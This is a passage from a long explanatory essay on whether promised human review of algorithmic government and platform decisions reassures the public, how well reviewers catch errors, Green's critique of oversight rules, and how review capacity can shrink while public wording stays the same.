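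But an honest agency would not necessarily do badly. Across the three settings, participants rated occasional review about as fair as an official working without a computer. The exception was school admissions, where deciding without a computer scored clearly higher. The researchers suggest this may be because a whole admissions board made the decision, while the other settings had a single official.

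Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, found that people similarly tolerated shared decisions, but with an important reservation. They asked 572 members of a German volunteer panel about the European Union's annual budget. Participants read one of three accounts of who decided how to spend it: politicians, an AI system, or politicians passing an AI system's suggestions. The budget was the same in all three.

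People rated the process and its results about equally well whether politicians decided alone or with the AI system's suggestions. When the AI system decided alone, they rated the process lower and were less willing to accept the decision. Yet they also saw decisions made by politicians with AI suggestions as highly automated, rating them 4.16 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.52 for the AI system alone. They seemed willing to accept a lot of automation as long as elected politicians made the final decision.

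Participants thought that citizens had less influence when politicians used the AI system's suggestions than when politicians decided alone, and less still when the AI system decided. Keeping politicians involved preserved the perceived fairness of the process but did not fully preserve the sense that citizens had a say. The experiment concerned an EU budget, which is a political decision that affects everyone, so the result may not apply to an official who reviews one person's benefit claim.

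*AI in the Public Eye* describes two experiments by Finnish researchers on assessing whether a family needs child welfare services. Both varied whether the office disclosed its use of an algorithm and whether a human took part in the decision. In the first, 932 civil servants considered the decision considerably more legitimate with either safeguard. The second, with a representative sample of citizens, found effects in the same direction, but they were smaller than among senior administrators. Officials who are impressed by a promise of human review may therefore overestimate how much it reassures the public.

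Naomi Aoki likewise concluded from an online experiment that an assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop" is important for public trust in AI.

### A signature or an explanation

For many applicants, the only sign that a person was involved in a decision is the name at the bottom of the letter. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested such letters on 4,250 people in Germany, chosen to match the population in age, gender and education. The letters were about a refugee who wanted to move, a mother who wanted a bilingual nursery place and a student applying for a master's degree.

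Some letters carried an official's signature, while others had no signature and stated that the decision was fully automated. The researchers also varied the explanation. Some letters gave none, some said that the decision followed the applicable regulations, some stated the general rule, and some explained how the rule applied to the applicant, for example by telling the mother that none of the nurseries she had chosen had a free place.

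Participants rated the outcome and the treatment of the applicant on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Without an explanation, the signed letters scored about 0.58 points higher than the automated ones. With an explanation that applied to the individual, the difference shrank to about 0.2 points.

An automated letter that explained why this applicant had been unsuccessful scored roughly 0.6 points higher than a signed letter that explained nothing. An agency that wants its decisions to seem fair may therefore do better to explain them properly than to put an official's name on them. Applicants can also check an explanation against the facts of their case much more easily than they can check a claim that somebody reviewed it.

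Explanations that told the applicant nothing also helped. Stating only that a decision followed the applicable regulations raised the score of signed letters by about 0.4 points and of automated letters by about 0.3. In the university example, this statement did as well as a real explanation when an official had signed the letter. A vague statement that an official was involved might also work, but the experiment did not test one.

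The signature meant that a human had made the decision, not reviewed a computer's proposal. The result is therefore more direct evidence for the value of visible human involvement than for the value of promising review.

### Why a person is reassuring

People may welcome a reviewer because they expect fewer mistakes. Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study thought the most accurate procedure was the one in which an official analysed every computer assessment. This perceived accuracy explained much of the procedure's advantage in fairness over an official working alone. The participants apparently assumed that an official and a computer would do better together than either would alone.

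The assumption that human review makes automated decisions more accurate is often wrong. In-Mind summarises research in which human involvement tended to make AI-based decisions less accurate, because people could not reliably tell good recommendations from bad ones. If an AI tool is right about 90 per cent of patients and doctors are right about 80 per cent, a doctor who overrules the tool may well introduce a mistake.

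Expected accuracy did not explain why people disliked decisions made by a computer alone. Participants expected the computer to be about as accurate as an official working alone, yet rated it as less fair, and the difference in fairness ratings remained after the researchers accounted for expected accuracy.

In-Mind offers several possible reasons. People tend to think that a human is better at considering individual circumstances, can explain a decision, can take responsibility for it and might be persuaded to change it. These beliefs are justified only if the review is effective. A human may also make an unfamiliar process feel more familiar, even if that person has no power.

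In-Mind also warns that such attitudes may change as people get used to AI. The surveys by Horvath and colleagues and by Starke and Lünich were both run in 2019, several years before AI chatbots became part of everyday life. Their figures are a better guide to what people value than to how much they value it now.

### When human involvement lowers legitimacy

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review several earlier studies in which people sometimes preferred algorithms to humans. In one, students considered a university's admissions algorithm fairer and less biased than a human committee. In another, Nagtegaal (2021) found that public employees thought algorithms fairer for simple tasks and humans fairer for complex ones.

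*Power in the Loop*, presented in August 2026, reports the clearest case against promising human involvement. It concerns China's Health Code, which combined an algorithm's assessment of infection risk with officials' decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. The paper examines how people judged a quarantine order when they were confident that they posed no risk. The researchers attributed the order either to a big-data model alone or to a process in which officials also took part. Respondents were less likely to call the order reasonable when officials took part.

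The effect remained after the researchers controlled for trust in local and central government, which makes respondents' general distrust of the government a less convincing explanation. The controls do not rule it out, however, since people in an authoritarian state may be reluctant to tell a survey how little they trust the authorities.

A more specific explanation is that people feared how officials would use their discretion. Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration, which can restrict access to services in cities, were more likely than others to consider the automated decision more legitimate. Members of the Communist Party tended to favour human involvement. This pattern is consistent with people judging officials by how those officials were likely to treat them. The researchers interpret it that way, but a difference between groups does not prove what their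 members were thinking.

People in China had good reason for such fears. The political scientist Patricia Thornton describes how authorities in the city of Zhengzhou switched residents' health codes in 2022, confirming suspicions that local governments could use the system to stifle dissent. For residents whose codes officials wrongly switched, the danger came from human involvement in the system. One of them, whose code was wrong for three days, filed a petition against the provincial health committee.

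There are weaker signs of the same concern in democracies. In the American experiment on fairness, police officers who decided where to patrol scored about the same as a computer (4.51 and 4.50 points), although officials in the other two settings scored better than the computer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police abuses, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, may have reduced trust in officers. They also cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021), in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had few Black members.

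Yet distrust of police officers did not make participants reject human review. They gave patrol decisions their highest rating when an officer analysed every computer assessment. Perhaps they hoped that the officer and the computer would act as checks on each other. The Chinese respondents may have seen officials as a way to bypass the algorithm rather than as a check on it.

Another possible explanation, unrelated to authoritarian government, is that the Chinese respondents were judging a decision they believed was wrong, while most of the other experiments asked people to judge a procedure before they knew how it would treat anybody in particular. People can hope beforehand that a reviewer will catch any mistake, but after a decision they believe is wrong, they may see the reviewer as someone who had the chance to catch the mistake and didn't.

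Some evidence from the United States fits this explanation. In Waldman and Martin's experiment, an additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the perceived legitimacy of human decision-makers by 14.84 points and that of software by 10.80. People may expect more of humans and resent their mistakes more. But the experiment compared humans with software, not software with and without a reviewer. To separate anger at a missed mistake from fear of official discretion, an experiment would have to vary both whether there is a reviewer and whether the outcome is correct.

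The German letters suggest that bad news alone does not turn people against officials. The mother in the nursery example was refused a place, but participants rated the signed refusal as fairer than the automated one. However, these participants had no particular reason to think the refusal was a mistake, whereas the Chinese respondents were confident theirs was.

### From ratings to behaviour

These experiments measured how people answered survey questions, not what they did after receiving a decision. People who give higher ratings might be more willing to comply, less likely to appeal or more likely to vote for a government that automates its services, but they might also behave no differently. An effect on appeals would be especially important because an applicant who believes that an official has already examined the file may see little point in appealing, and a wrong decision would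 then stand.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge that people may respond differently to a hypothetical decision than to a real one. They defend their method by citing earlier research in which vignettes predicted actual behaviour well when people compared options with different features. That research applies better to the British survey, in which people compared whole systems, than to their own experiment, in which each participant saw only one level of human involvement. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked whether participants would want the procedure if the decision affected them personally, and the answers hardly differed from those about the general public. But participants were still only imagining the decision, and people who are actually refused a school place may respond differently.

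Vignettes also give people information they would rarely have otherwise. Horvath and colleagues point out that citizens may never see a full description of a system and may not look for one. A participant reading 50 words will notice that a professional oversees the decision. An applicant might miss the same sentence on the second page of a letter, or ignore it after reading many similar assurances. The effect could therefore be smaller outside an experiment.

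The effect of promising human review could also be larger for some people than the experiments show. Survey participants do not depend on the outcome, but somebody about to lose a benefit may care a great deal about having a human to talk to. The samples make this harder to judge, because Mechanical Turk workers and members of a volunteer panel are used to doing things online, and the British results suggest that people who prefer personal contact value an official more.

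Finally, participants generally had to take the description as true, including any statement that an official analysed every case. The experiments can therefore estimate how much people value review that they believe in, but not whether applicants would notice a false promise or how long its effect would last. Other experiments test what happens when people learn that the review was only nominal.

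## The argument that oversight rules legitimise flawed algorithms

If a promise of human review makes people more willing to accept an automated system, it can also make them more willing to accept a bad one. Green, whose survey found that lawmakers rarely cite evidence for human oversight, argues that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies require. The policies therefore reduce scrutiny of algorithms without making them less harmful, and they shift the blame from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff. Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not make every algorithm acceptable, because some uses would be unjust even if the software made no mistakes.

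Many experiments have tested whether people catch a machine's errors. There is much less evidence on scrutiny and blame, and Green's argument about them relies mostly on examples.

### What the 41 policies ask

Green grouped the policies by what each one emphasises.

| What the policy does | Number | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation | An agency can avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything |
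| Emphasises human discretion | 14 | Canada's rules for federal agencies | People often follow bad advice and override good advice |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | The policies do not define "meaningful", and its usual ingredients do not reliably improve decisions |

These counts cover a collection of 41 documents, not all the world's laws. Twenty-three of the documents were passed or proposed laws, and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned controversial American tools that predict crime or child neglect, and included manuals and court rulings. All ten emphasised human discretion, and they make up most of the documents that did.

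Restrictions on solely automated decisions often don't cover the systems that worry people most, such as those in criminal justice and child welfare, because a person usually makes the final decision there. Twelve of the laws let people ask for human review after an automated decision, but someone who is refused help with the rent would have to know about this right, use it, and manage without the money in the meantime.

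Policies that call for meaningful human input usually state that reviewers should understand the algorithm, weigh all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree. Green replies that judges already have that authority, that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and that automation bias persists even after training.

### How often reviewers catch errors

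Green cites research showing that London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges in several places, by contrast, have frequently overridden an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green considers these overrides harmful, and the racial difference supports that view. But an override is not necessarily a mistake, because judges may have to consider things that the tool leaves out.

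A more recent experiment tested what happens when trusted software begins to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI system had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests, but its accuracy during the experiment fell from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, then 50, and finally zero.

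The participants' own accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first ten recordings to 58 per cent in the last ten. The system was wrong about all of the last ten, so participants were right only when they overruled it. This means they caught 58 per cent of its errors, while tossing a coin would have caught about half. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

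Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the system's recommendation. Green had described this technique as promising because it makes people think for themselves first. It did not improve overall accuracy, and in the last ten recordings the participants who used it caught 52 per cent of the errors, compared with 65 per cent for the others. They seem to have lost trust in themselves faster than in the system, since their confidence in their first answers declined even though those answers did not become less accurate.

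While the system was 90 per cent accurate, participants would have done better to accept all its recommendations. Once it deteriorated, they were more accurate than the system alone but less accurate than participants were before they saw its advice. A hospital with failing software would thus do better to have a doctor check it than to use it unchecked, and better still to switch it off and let the doctor decide alone.

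The experiment was artificial. Real systems rarely become wrong about everything, and the participants could not examine the patients. In the last ten recordings, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sound and the picture, so the wrong recommendations may not fully explain those results. But real doctors have less time and more distractions, which could make errors harder to catch.

Radiologists did even worse in the mammogram experiment mentioned earlier. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that wrong suggestions reduced the share of images rated correctly from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The suggestions came from a simulated system, so rates in hospitals may differ.

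People can benefit from a system overall and still miss its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals, in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that an AI assistant for pathologists improved their overall performance but misled them on difficult cases. An agency could truthfully report that its staff make better decisions with software even while its reviewers miss most of the software's mistakes.

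There is also evidence that reviewers catch some errors in real work. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. In Michigan, the unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes people often did not check, accused them of fraud and, if they did not reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that 93 per cent of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole difference, and a 44 per cent error rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud.

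Green is therefore right that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors, but review can still prevent some of the harm.

### *State v. Loomis*

Green's main example of false reassurance is a ruling about Eric Loomis's prison sentence. Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that compares defendants with similar offenders to estimate their risk of committing another crime. Loomis scored high on all three of its measures.

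The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge refused probation, citing the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. The two sentences totalled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Eric Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS in his sentencing violated his right to due process, partly because its developer, Northpointe, would not disclose how it calculated the scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld his sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It held that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence and are expected to use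 their discretion in weighing the score.

The sentencing judge had said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The justices accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the scores little or no weight.

Green finds this reasoning contradictory. A risk assessment can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so if it is not allowed to change any, judges have no reason to look at it.

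Green slightly overstates the contradiction, because the ruling did allow the scores to affect some decisions. Judges could use them to set conditions such as drug tests or electronic monitoring. But judges could also use them to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that scores may not determine who goes there. A judge might try to give the score some weight without letting it decide the matter, but in a close case even a little weight is enough to decide it.

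Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS along with other factors but may not "rely" on it. To follow this rule, judges must know how much a score has influenced them. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led people to put more weight on risk without realising it. The sentencing judge's assurance was therefore weak evidence that the scores had made no difference, although the judge had given other reasons for the sentence.

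The ruling also requires written warnings in every report that contains COMPAS scores. One warning is that some studies have questioned whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. Another is that nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population. Research on whether such warnings work is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a series of experiments with non-experts, found that a warning made people less likely to take on an AI system's bias in a simulated medical task. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

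Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how the program worked and got few answers. Yet the court had refused a brief from Northpointe, over Abrahamson's objection. Trial judges thus had to guard against flaws in a program that the state's highest court did not understand.

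The ruling did help the reputation of COMPAS, at least in the way the program's vendor, equivant, presented it. The company's web page *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* carries the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The page quotes the condition that judges must observe the court's limitations, but a county looking for a risk assessment might mainly notice that a supreme court had approved this one. The ruling also exposed COMPAS to some additional scrutiny by putting its weaknesses in front of every judge who receives a score.

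### The Detroit arrest and the moral crumple zone

Green's clearest example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies that produced the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief did the same on national television in 2021, calling the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". By then, the department had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

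Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but puts more responsibility on the police chief and the vendors. They introduced the technology in the American city with the largest share of Black residents, even though it was known to have low accuracy on Black faces and many residents opposed it. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

With an error rate that high, even excellent reviewers would let many mistakes through. Suppose the system produces 100 matches, of which 4 are correct. If investigators recognise all 4 and catch nine in ten of the wrong ones, they will still accept about 10 wrong matches, which is more than two thirds of all the matches they accept. Investigators could still avoid wrongful arrests by treating each match only as a lead and finding other evidence, which they failed to do in this case.

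*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who bears the moral and legal responsibility when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the person protects the system, often without anybody having planned it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when the reactor was losing it. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct display of the water level. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters. Early news reports nevertheless focused on human error.

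A safety driver in a self-driving car is in a similar position. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the woman at the wheel faced possible criminal charges. Wagner cites research in which drivers needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control of an automated car and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control. Wagner argues that the safety driver is there to reassure the public and give people someone to hold liable.

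The Detroit detective fits Elish's description less well. A driver may have no time to prevent a crash, but an investigator can compare two photographs or look for other evidence before making an arrest. So the detective may deserve some blame, but disciplining the detective does not address the decision to buy the system.

Having an operator to blame can protect the people who chose a system, but outside investigators may still find them at fault. Crootof and colleagues recall that Boeing first blamed the pilots for two crashes of its 737 Max, which killed 346 people. Investigators then found a flaw in the automated flight controls and discovered that the company had misled the regulator about them. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. By contrast, after ten sailors died in a 2017 collision involving the destroyer USS John McCain, which had a confusing navigation system, the US Navy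 charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

### Whether the rules lower scrutiny

Green infers that oversight rules reduce scrutiny, but does not measure the effect. If people believe that somebody is checking an algorithm, they have less reason to question whether the government should be using it. Governments and vendors can then praise the algorithm when it works and blame the reviewer when it fails, as Austria's employment service did when it called its algorithm a "second opinion".

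The experiments on acceptance support part of this reasoning. Participants generally rated software more favourably when a person was involved, though often only slightly. But auditors, journalists, courts and legislators also scrutinise these systems, and a survey of the public cannot measure what they do. A direct test, which Green does not offer, would compare similar agencies with and without an oversight rule and count how many systems each rejected, audited or withdrew.

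Some of Green's own examples are evidence against this argument. The ten documents about American risk assessments emphasised human discretion because the tools were already under heavy public scrutiny. Several American cities and states banned or suspended police use of facial recognition, even though officers decide what to do with a match. In Austria, the data protection authority prohibited the employment service's algorithm even though advisers had the final say. These cases show that human oversight does not end scrutiny, but not how much more scrutiny there would have been without it.

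Criticism of human oversight has become common. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, notes that critics in 2026 called the human in the loop "procedural theater" and a "comforting distraction". Dooling's *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* makes a similar complaint about the language of American regulators. Specialists, at least, are not easily reassured by promises of human review, but they are not the people most likely to have an application refused.

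Defenders of oversight rules can reply that imperfect review is better than none. The Michigan figures and the later part of the heart-sound experiment support this reply. Green would answer that a government can also choose not to use the algorithm. Whether the rule does harm therefore depends on what an agency would do without it. The rule does harm if the agency would otherwise give up a flawed system because it could not defend it without a reviewer, but if the agency would run the system anyway, removing the reviewer makes things worse.

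A Michigan agency used an algorithm to accuse people of fraud with no human involvement. The state agreed to have a person involved in every fraud determination only after a class-action lawsuit. The case shows that an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm without a promise of human review to legitimise it, though one case cannot show what most agencies would do.

### Other reasons to involve a person

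Most of the research that Green cites tests whether people improve decisions. Crootof and colleagues argue that a person in the loop may serve other purposes, and list nine possible roles: correcting decisions, keeping a system safe when it fails, giving reasons, protecting dignity, taking responsibility, standing in for human values, slowing the process down, preserving jobs, and connecting the system to its users. A housing official who has to sign every refusal might limit how many the office can send in a day, even if they never notice a mistake.

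Evidence that people are poor at catching errors counts against only some of these roles. But a public statement that a person checks every decision will usually suggest that the person corrects mistakes. If officials are actually there to listen to applicants or to slow the software down, the agency should say so. If they are there to take responsibility, the role itself may create the moral crumple zone that worries Green.

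Crootof and colleagues warn of what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they respond to an algorithm's weakness by simply adding a person with the matching strength, overlooking how the person and the algorithm affect each other. For example, a new system can leave staff with hours of monitoring, which people do badly, while their skills at the original task fade. They argue that the law should therefore deal with the whole arrangement, including training, screens and organisation, as it already does for nuclear reactors and railways.

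Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts Green's view that the problem needs an institutional solution, but wants to design human oversight around the likelihood that reviewers will fail. Laux distinguishes people who can influence a decision before the system produces it, such as a judge who reads a risk score, from people who can only correct it afterwards, such as an auditor who checks the records. Both may lack competence or have bad incentives, and these problems need different safeguards. More training might help a judge who misunderstands the score but not one who fears criticism for releasing somebody.

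Laux's proposal draws on democracies, which limit the power of officials partly because they do not fully trust them. Its six principles are justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. Under these principles, an agency would not depend on one reviewer being careful all day. Laux derives the principles from political theory and has not tested whether they help reviewers catch more errors.

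The EU has since moved some way in this direction. *Beyond Automation* explains that the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act also requires developers to enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Awareness may also not be enough, given Green's evidence that training does not eliminate the bias.

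### Green's alternative

Green proposes to replace reliance on human oversight with "institutional oversight". Before an agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify the system in writing, and the public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve it.

In the written justification, a housing office would first have to show that its software is suitable for the decision. Some uses would be forbidden however well the software worked, as Green thinks police facial recognition should be. For other uses, suitability would depend on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Calculating support from somebody's income and rent might need little discretion, so a well-tested program could do most of it. Deciding whether an applicant had a good reason for missing a deadline needs much more, and if the program is also unreliable,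 officials should decide without it. In intermediate cases, people should keep deciding alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

An office that wanted officials to review the software's decisions would also need evidence that they could catch its errors. Green suggests testing this first on ordinary people, because those experiments are quick and cheap, and then on the officials who would use the software. If the officials could not catch its errors, the office could not use the software with their review. If they could, the office would keep monitoring how they used it, for instance by checking whether they overrode it more often for one racial group than for another.

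The office would then publish its report for approval. A city council could vote on a local system after a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

This would take time and money. A small town might not be able to afford the experiments, and a large agency would have to pay for them before knowing whether it could use the software. The delay would also be harmful if the software was better than the officials it would assist, and Green cites evidence that some algorithms predict more accurately and fairly than public servants. The proposal might also discourage human review, because an agency that could justify letting the algorithm decide alone would not need to test reviewers.

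Public approval could also give false reassurance, just as Green says human oversight does. Council members may not understand the evidence, and a vendor could advertise their vote as equivant advertised the *Loomis* ruling. But a vote would at least show who chose the system, which would make it harder to blame everything on a frontline official. Green admits that the problem of properly involving the public is still unsolved.

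The closest precedent Green describes is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Since 2018, it has required city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. A department must publish a report on how it intends to use the technology, what effects it may have and how the department will govern it, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting before voting. Green does not say how often the council has refused a request or whether its votes have prevented harm, and the ordinance covers only surveillance. Canada and Washington State require agencies to assess algorithms in advance, but none of the policies in Green's survey required an agency to test its reviewers and its algorithm together before using them on the public.

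## How the promise outlasts the capacity to review

An agency could test its reviewers before adopting an algorithm, as Green proposes, and lose most of them a year later. Its review capacity depends on reviewer hours, the number of cases and the time each one takes, so it falls when managers cut staff or the caseload grows. The public statement that a person checks every decision stays the same until somebody rewrites it, and usually nothing forces anyone to do so.

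### Minutes per case

A simple formula gives the average time available for each case:

minutes per case = reviewer hours × 60 ÷ cases

In an invented example, a national housing office decides 60,000 applications for help with rent each month. Its 70 reviewers each spend 140 hours a month on review, so each application gets 9.8 minutes. The office then cuts the team to 14, which leaves 1.96 minutes per application. The same would happen if the office kept all 70 reviewers but applications rose to 300,000 a month.

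Before and after the cut, the office tells applicants that a person reviews every case. That statement remains true as long as somebody opens each file, looks at the software's recommendation and clicks a button.

Two minutes is only an average. If the 14 reviewers spent 20 minutes on each of the 3,000 hardest applications, they would have about one minute for each of the other 57,000. Like the Austrian advisers, they could also save time by simply agreeing with the software.

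Less time does not always mean worse review, since software that gathers the documents and flags inconsistencies could save a reviewer several minutes of searching. But the office would have to show that its reviewers still correct as large a share of the wrong recommendations in two minutes as they did in nearly ten. The formula cannot show this, though it can show that a promise has become implausible, for example if the average file takes six minutes to read.

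Some real workloads leave far less than two minutes. In a House of Lords exchange recorded on Parallel Parliament's *TikTok* page, a speaker cited a British TikTok moderator who reported having to check 1,200 videos every working day. Over eight hours without a break, that is 24 seconds per video. The figure comes from one moderator. Some videos take only a moment to judge, but judging others may require looking up a joke, a slang term or a recent news event.

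### Why nobody changes the wording

The manager who cuts the review team may never read the letters that applicants receive. Those letters often come from a template, and lawyers may have approved the sentence promising human review years ago. Changing it could require several departments to agree.

The people who speak for an organisation also tend to work apart from those who run its reviews. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned social media companies in 2025 and again in 2026. At the first hearing, Wifredo Fernández, representing X, told MPs "I am not a safety professional", according to the committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025). The committee's *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026) records that at the second hearing he agreed with an MP who suggested he had no part in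 the decisions he was explaining. Companies have ordinary reasons to send public policy staff to a parliament, but a spokesperson who learns about the reviews from a briefing can repeat an old description in good faith.

Liability gives organisations another reason to keep the wording. A company that announces it has stopped reviewing every case invites questions about the cases it decided earlier. The announcement may also weaken the company's legal position. The Austrian employment service, for example, relied on its advisers' final say to defend its algorithm in court. But a plainly false statement is also a legal risk, so a careful lawyer might replace it with something vaguer, which reduces both risks.

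A vaguely worded promise can remain true after almost any staff cut. On its privacy page, Meta refers to "thousands of people" in public policy, legal, product and other teams who work to embed privacy and safety in its operations. It also says everyone at the company is responsible for getting privacy right. Both statements could remain true even if Meta dismissed every specialist privacy reviewer.

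A familiar term can also stay in use while the work it describes changes. In December 2024 Meta told the committee that its third-party fact-checking programme was a "key part" of its approach to misinformation. By the hearing in February 2025 it was moving to "community notes" in the United States, where users write and rate comments that add context to posts. Meta's representative, Chris Yiu, said "we are not ending fact-checking on our platforms". His colleague Rebecca Stimson told MPs a year later that community notes were "a different form of fact-checking". Meta had announced the change openly, and its outside fact-checkers continued to work in Britain, but for American users "fact-checking" had come to mean work done by other users.

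### From every case to appeals

An office that loses reviewers can spend less time on each case or review fewer cases. The housing office could still spend 9.8 minutes on each review if its 14 remaining reviewers looked only at the 12,000 most complex applications. If it later reviewed only appeals, and 3 per cent of applicants appealed, it would need about two reviewers.

| What the office tells applicants | Cases reviewed each month | Reviewers needed at 9.8 minutes a case |
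|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every case | 60,000 | 70 |
| A person reviews complex cases | 12,000 | 14 |
| You can ask a person to review your case | 1,800 | about 2 |

Each of these statements can be honest, and reviewing fewer cases closely may be better than glancing at all of them. An applicant with a complicated case would probably prefer ten minutes of a reviewer's attention to two.

If software decides which cases are complex enough for human review, a mistake that makes a case look simple also keeps it from the reviewers. The background check that wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, for example, may have looked like a routine match. Review on appeal reaches only the people who ask for it, so an office could report that its reviewers handle every appeal carefully while most of the wrong refusals never reach them.

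The office may also never announce the change. "Our decisions are subject to human oversight" would fit all three rows of the table, so an office that started with this statement on its website could go from 70 reviewers to two without changing it.

### TikTok's moderators in London

Well-documented cases in which a dated promise can be compared with dated staffing figures are hard to find. Organisations publicise their reviewers more readily than they publish how many they have or how many cases each one handles. Public agencies also have limited staff for their caseloads, and both Michigan and Australia reduced human involvement in their welfare checks when they automated them. Among companies, TikTok is unusually well documented because it had to explain itself to Parliament before and after it cut staff.

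TikTok promised that software would check every upload and pass some to people, not that a person would watch every video. Its users upload about 100 million videos a day, so watching them all would take more than 83,000 moderators on duty daily, even if each watched 1,200.

At the February 2025 hearing Alistair Law, TikTok's director of public policy for the UK and Ireland, said that software was good at detecting things like pornography and blood. Other material, including hateful behaviour and misinformation, might go to human moderators, he said, who had to use their "nuance, skills and training". He also said that TikTok had "tens of thousands" of trust and safety professionals around the world. Law wrote in TikTok's letter that April, *Follow-ups from 25 February oral evidence session* (2025), that AI systems reviewed all uploads, which were then "escalated for human review if potential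 issues are identified".

In August 2025 TikTok announced cuts to its British safety staff. LBC's *TikTok must say how it will protect children from harmful content* reported that the plan put more than 400 London jobs at risk. Unions and online safety groups warned in an open letter, the TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*, that the plan would effectively end content moderation in London. Quinn's *Campaigners Demand TikTok “Comes Clean” Over AI Job Cuts* reported that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, wrote to TikTok that the cuts appeared to contradict "clear commitments" the company had recently made.

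Law replied that most of the people affected were not front-line moderators. About a third worked in a team whose tasks included labelling data for AI systems. He said that the changes would make moderation faster and more effective, and that automation already accounted for 86 per cent of the harmful content TikTok removed. In November a spokesperson added that TikTok had long combined AI with human moderators and "will continue to do so", according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). That assurance does not specify how many moderators TikTok will keep, so it would still be true if the company kept only a tenth of them.

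Law confirmed at the March 2026 hearing that TikTok had completed the cuts at the end of 2025. An MP cited a Sky News report that redundancies had already taken place while TikTok was still calling them proposals. Law denied this, saying that some employees had signed settlements by then but the company was still consulting others, in keeping with British employment law. So a company can have a legal reason to describe its old staffing as current while some staff are already leaving.

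In April 2026 Law sent the committee figures in TikTok's favour, which TikTok (2026) set out for the last quarters of 2024 and 2025.
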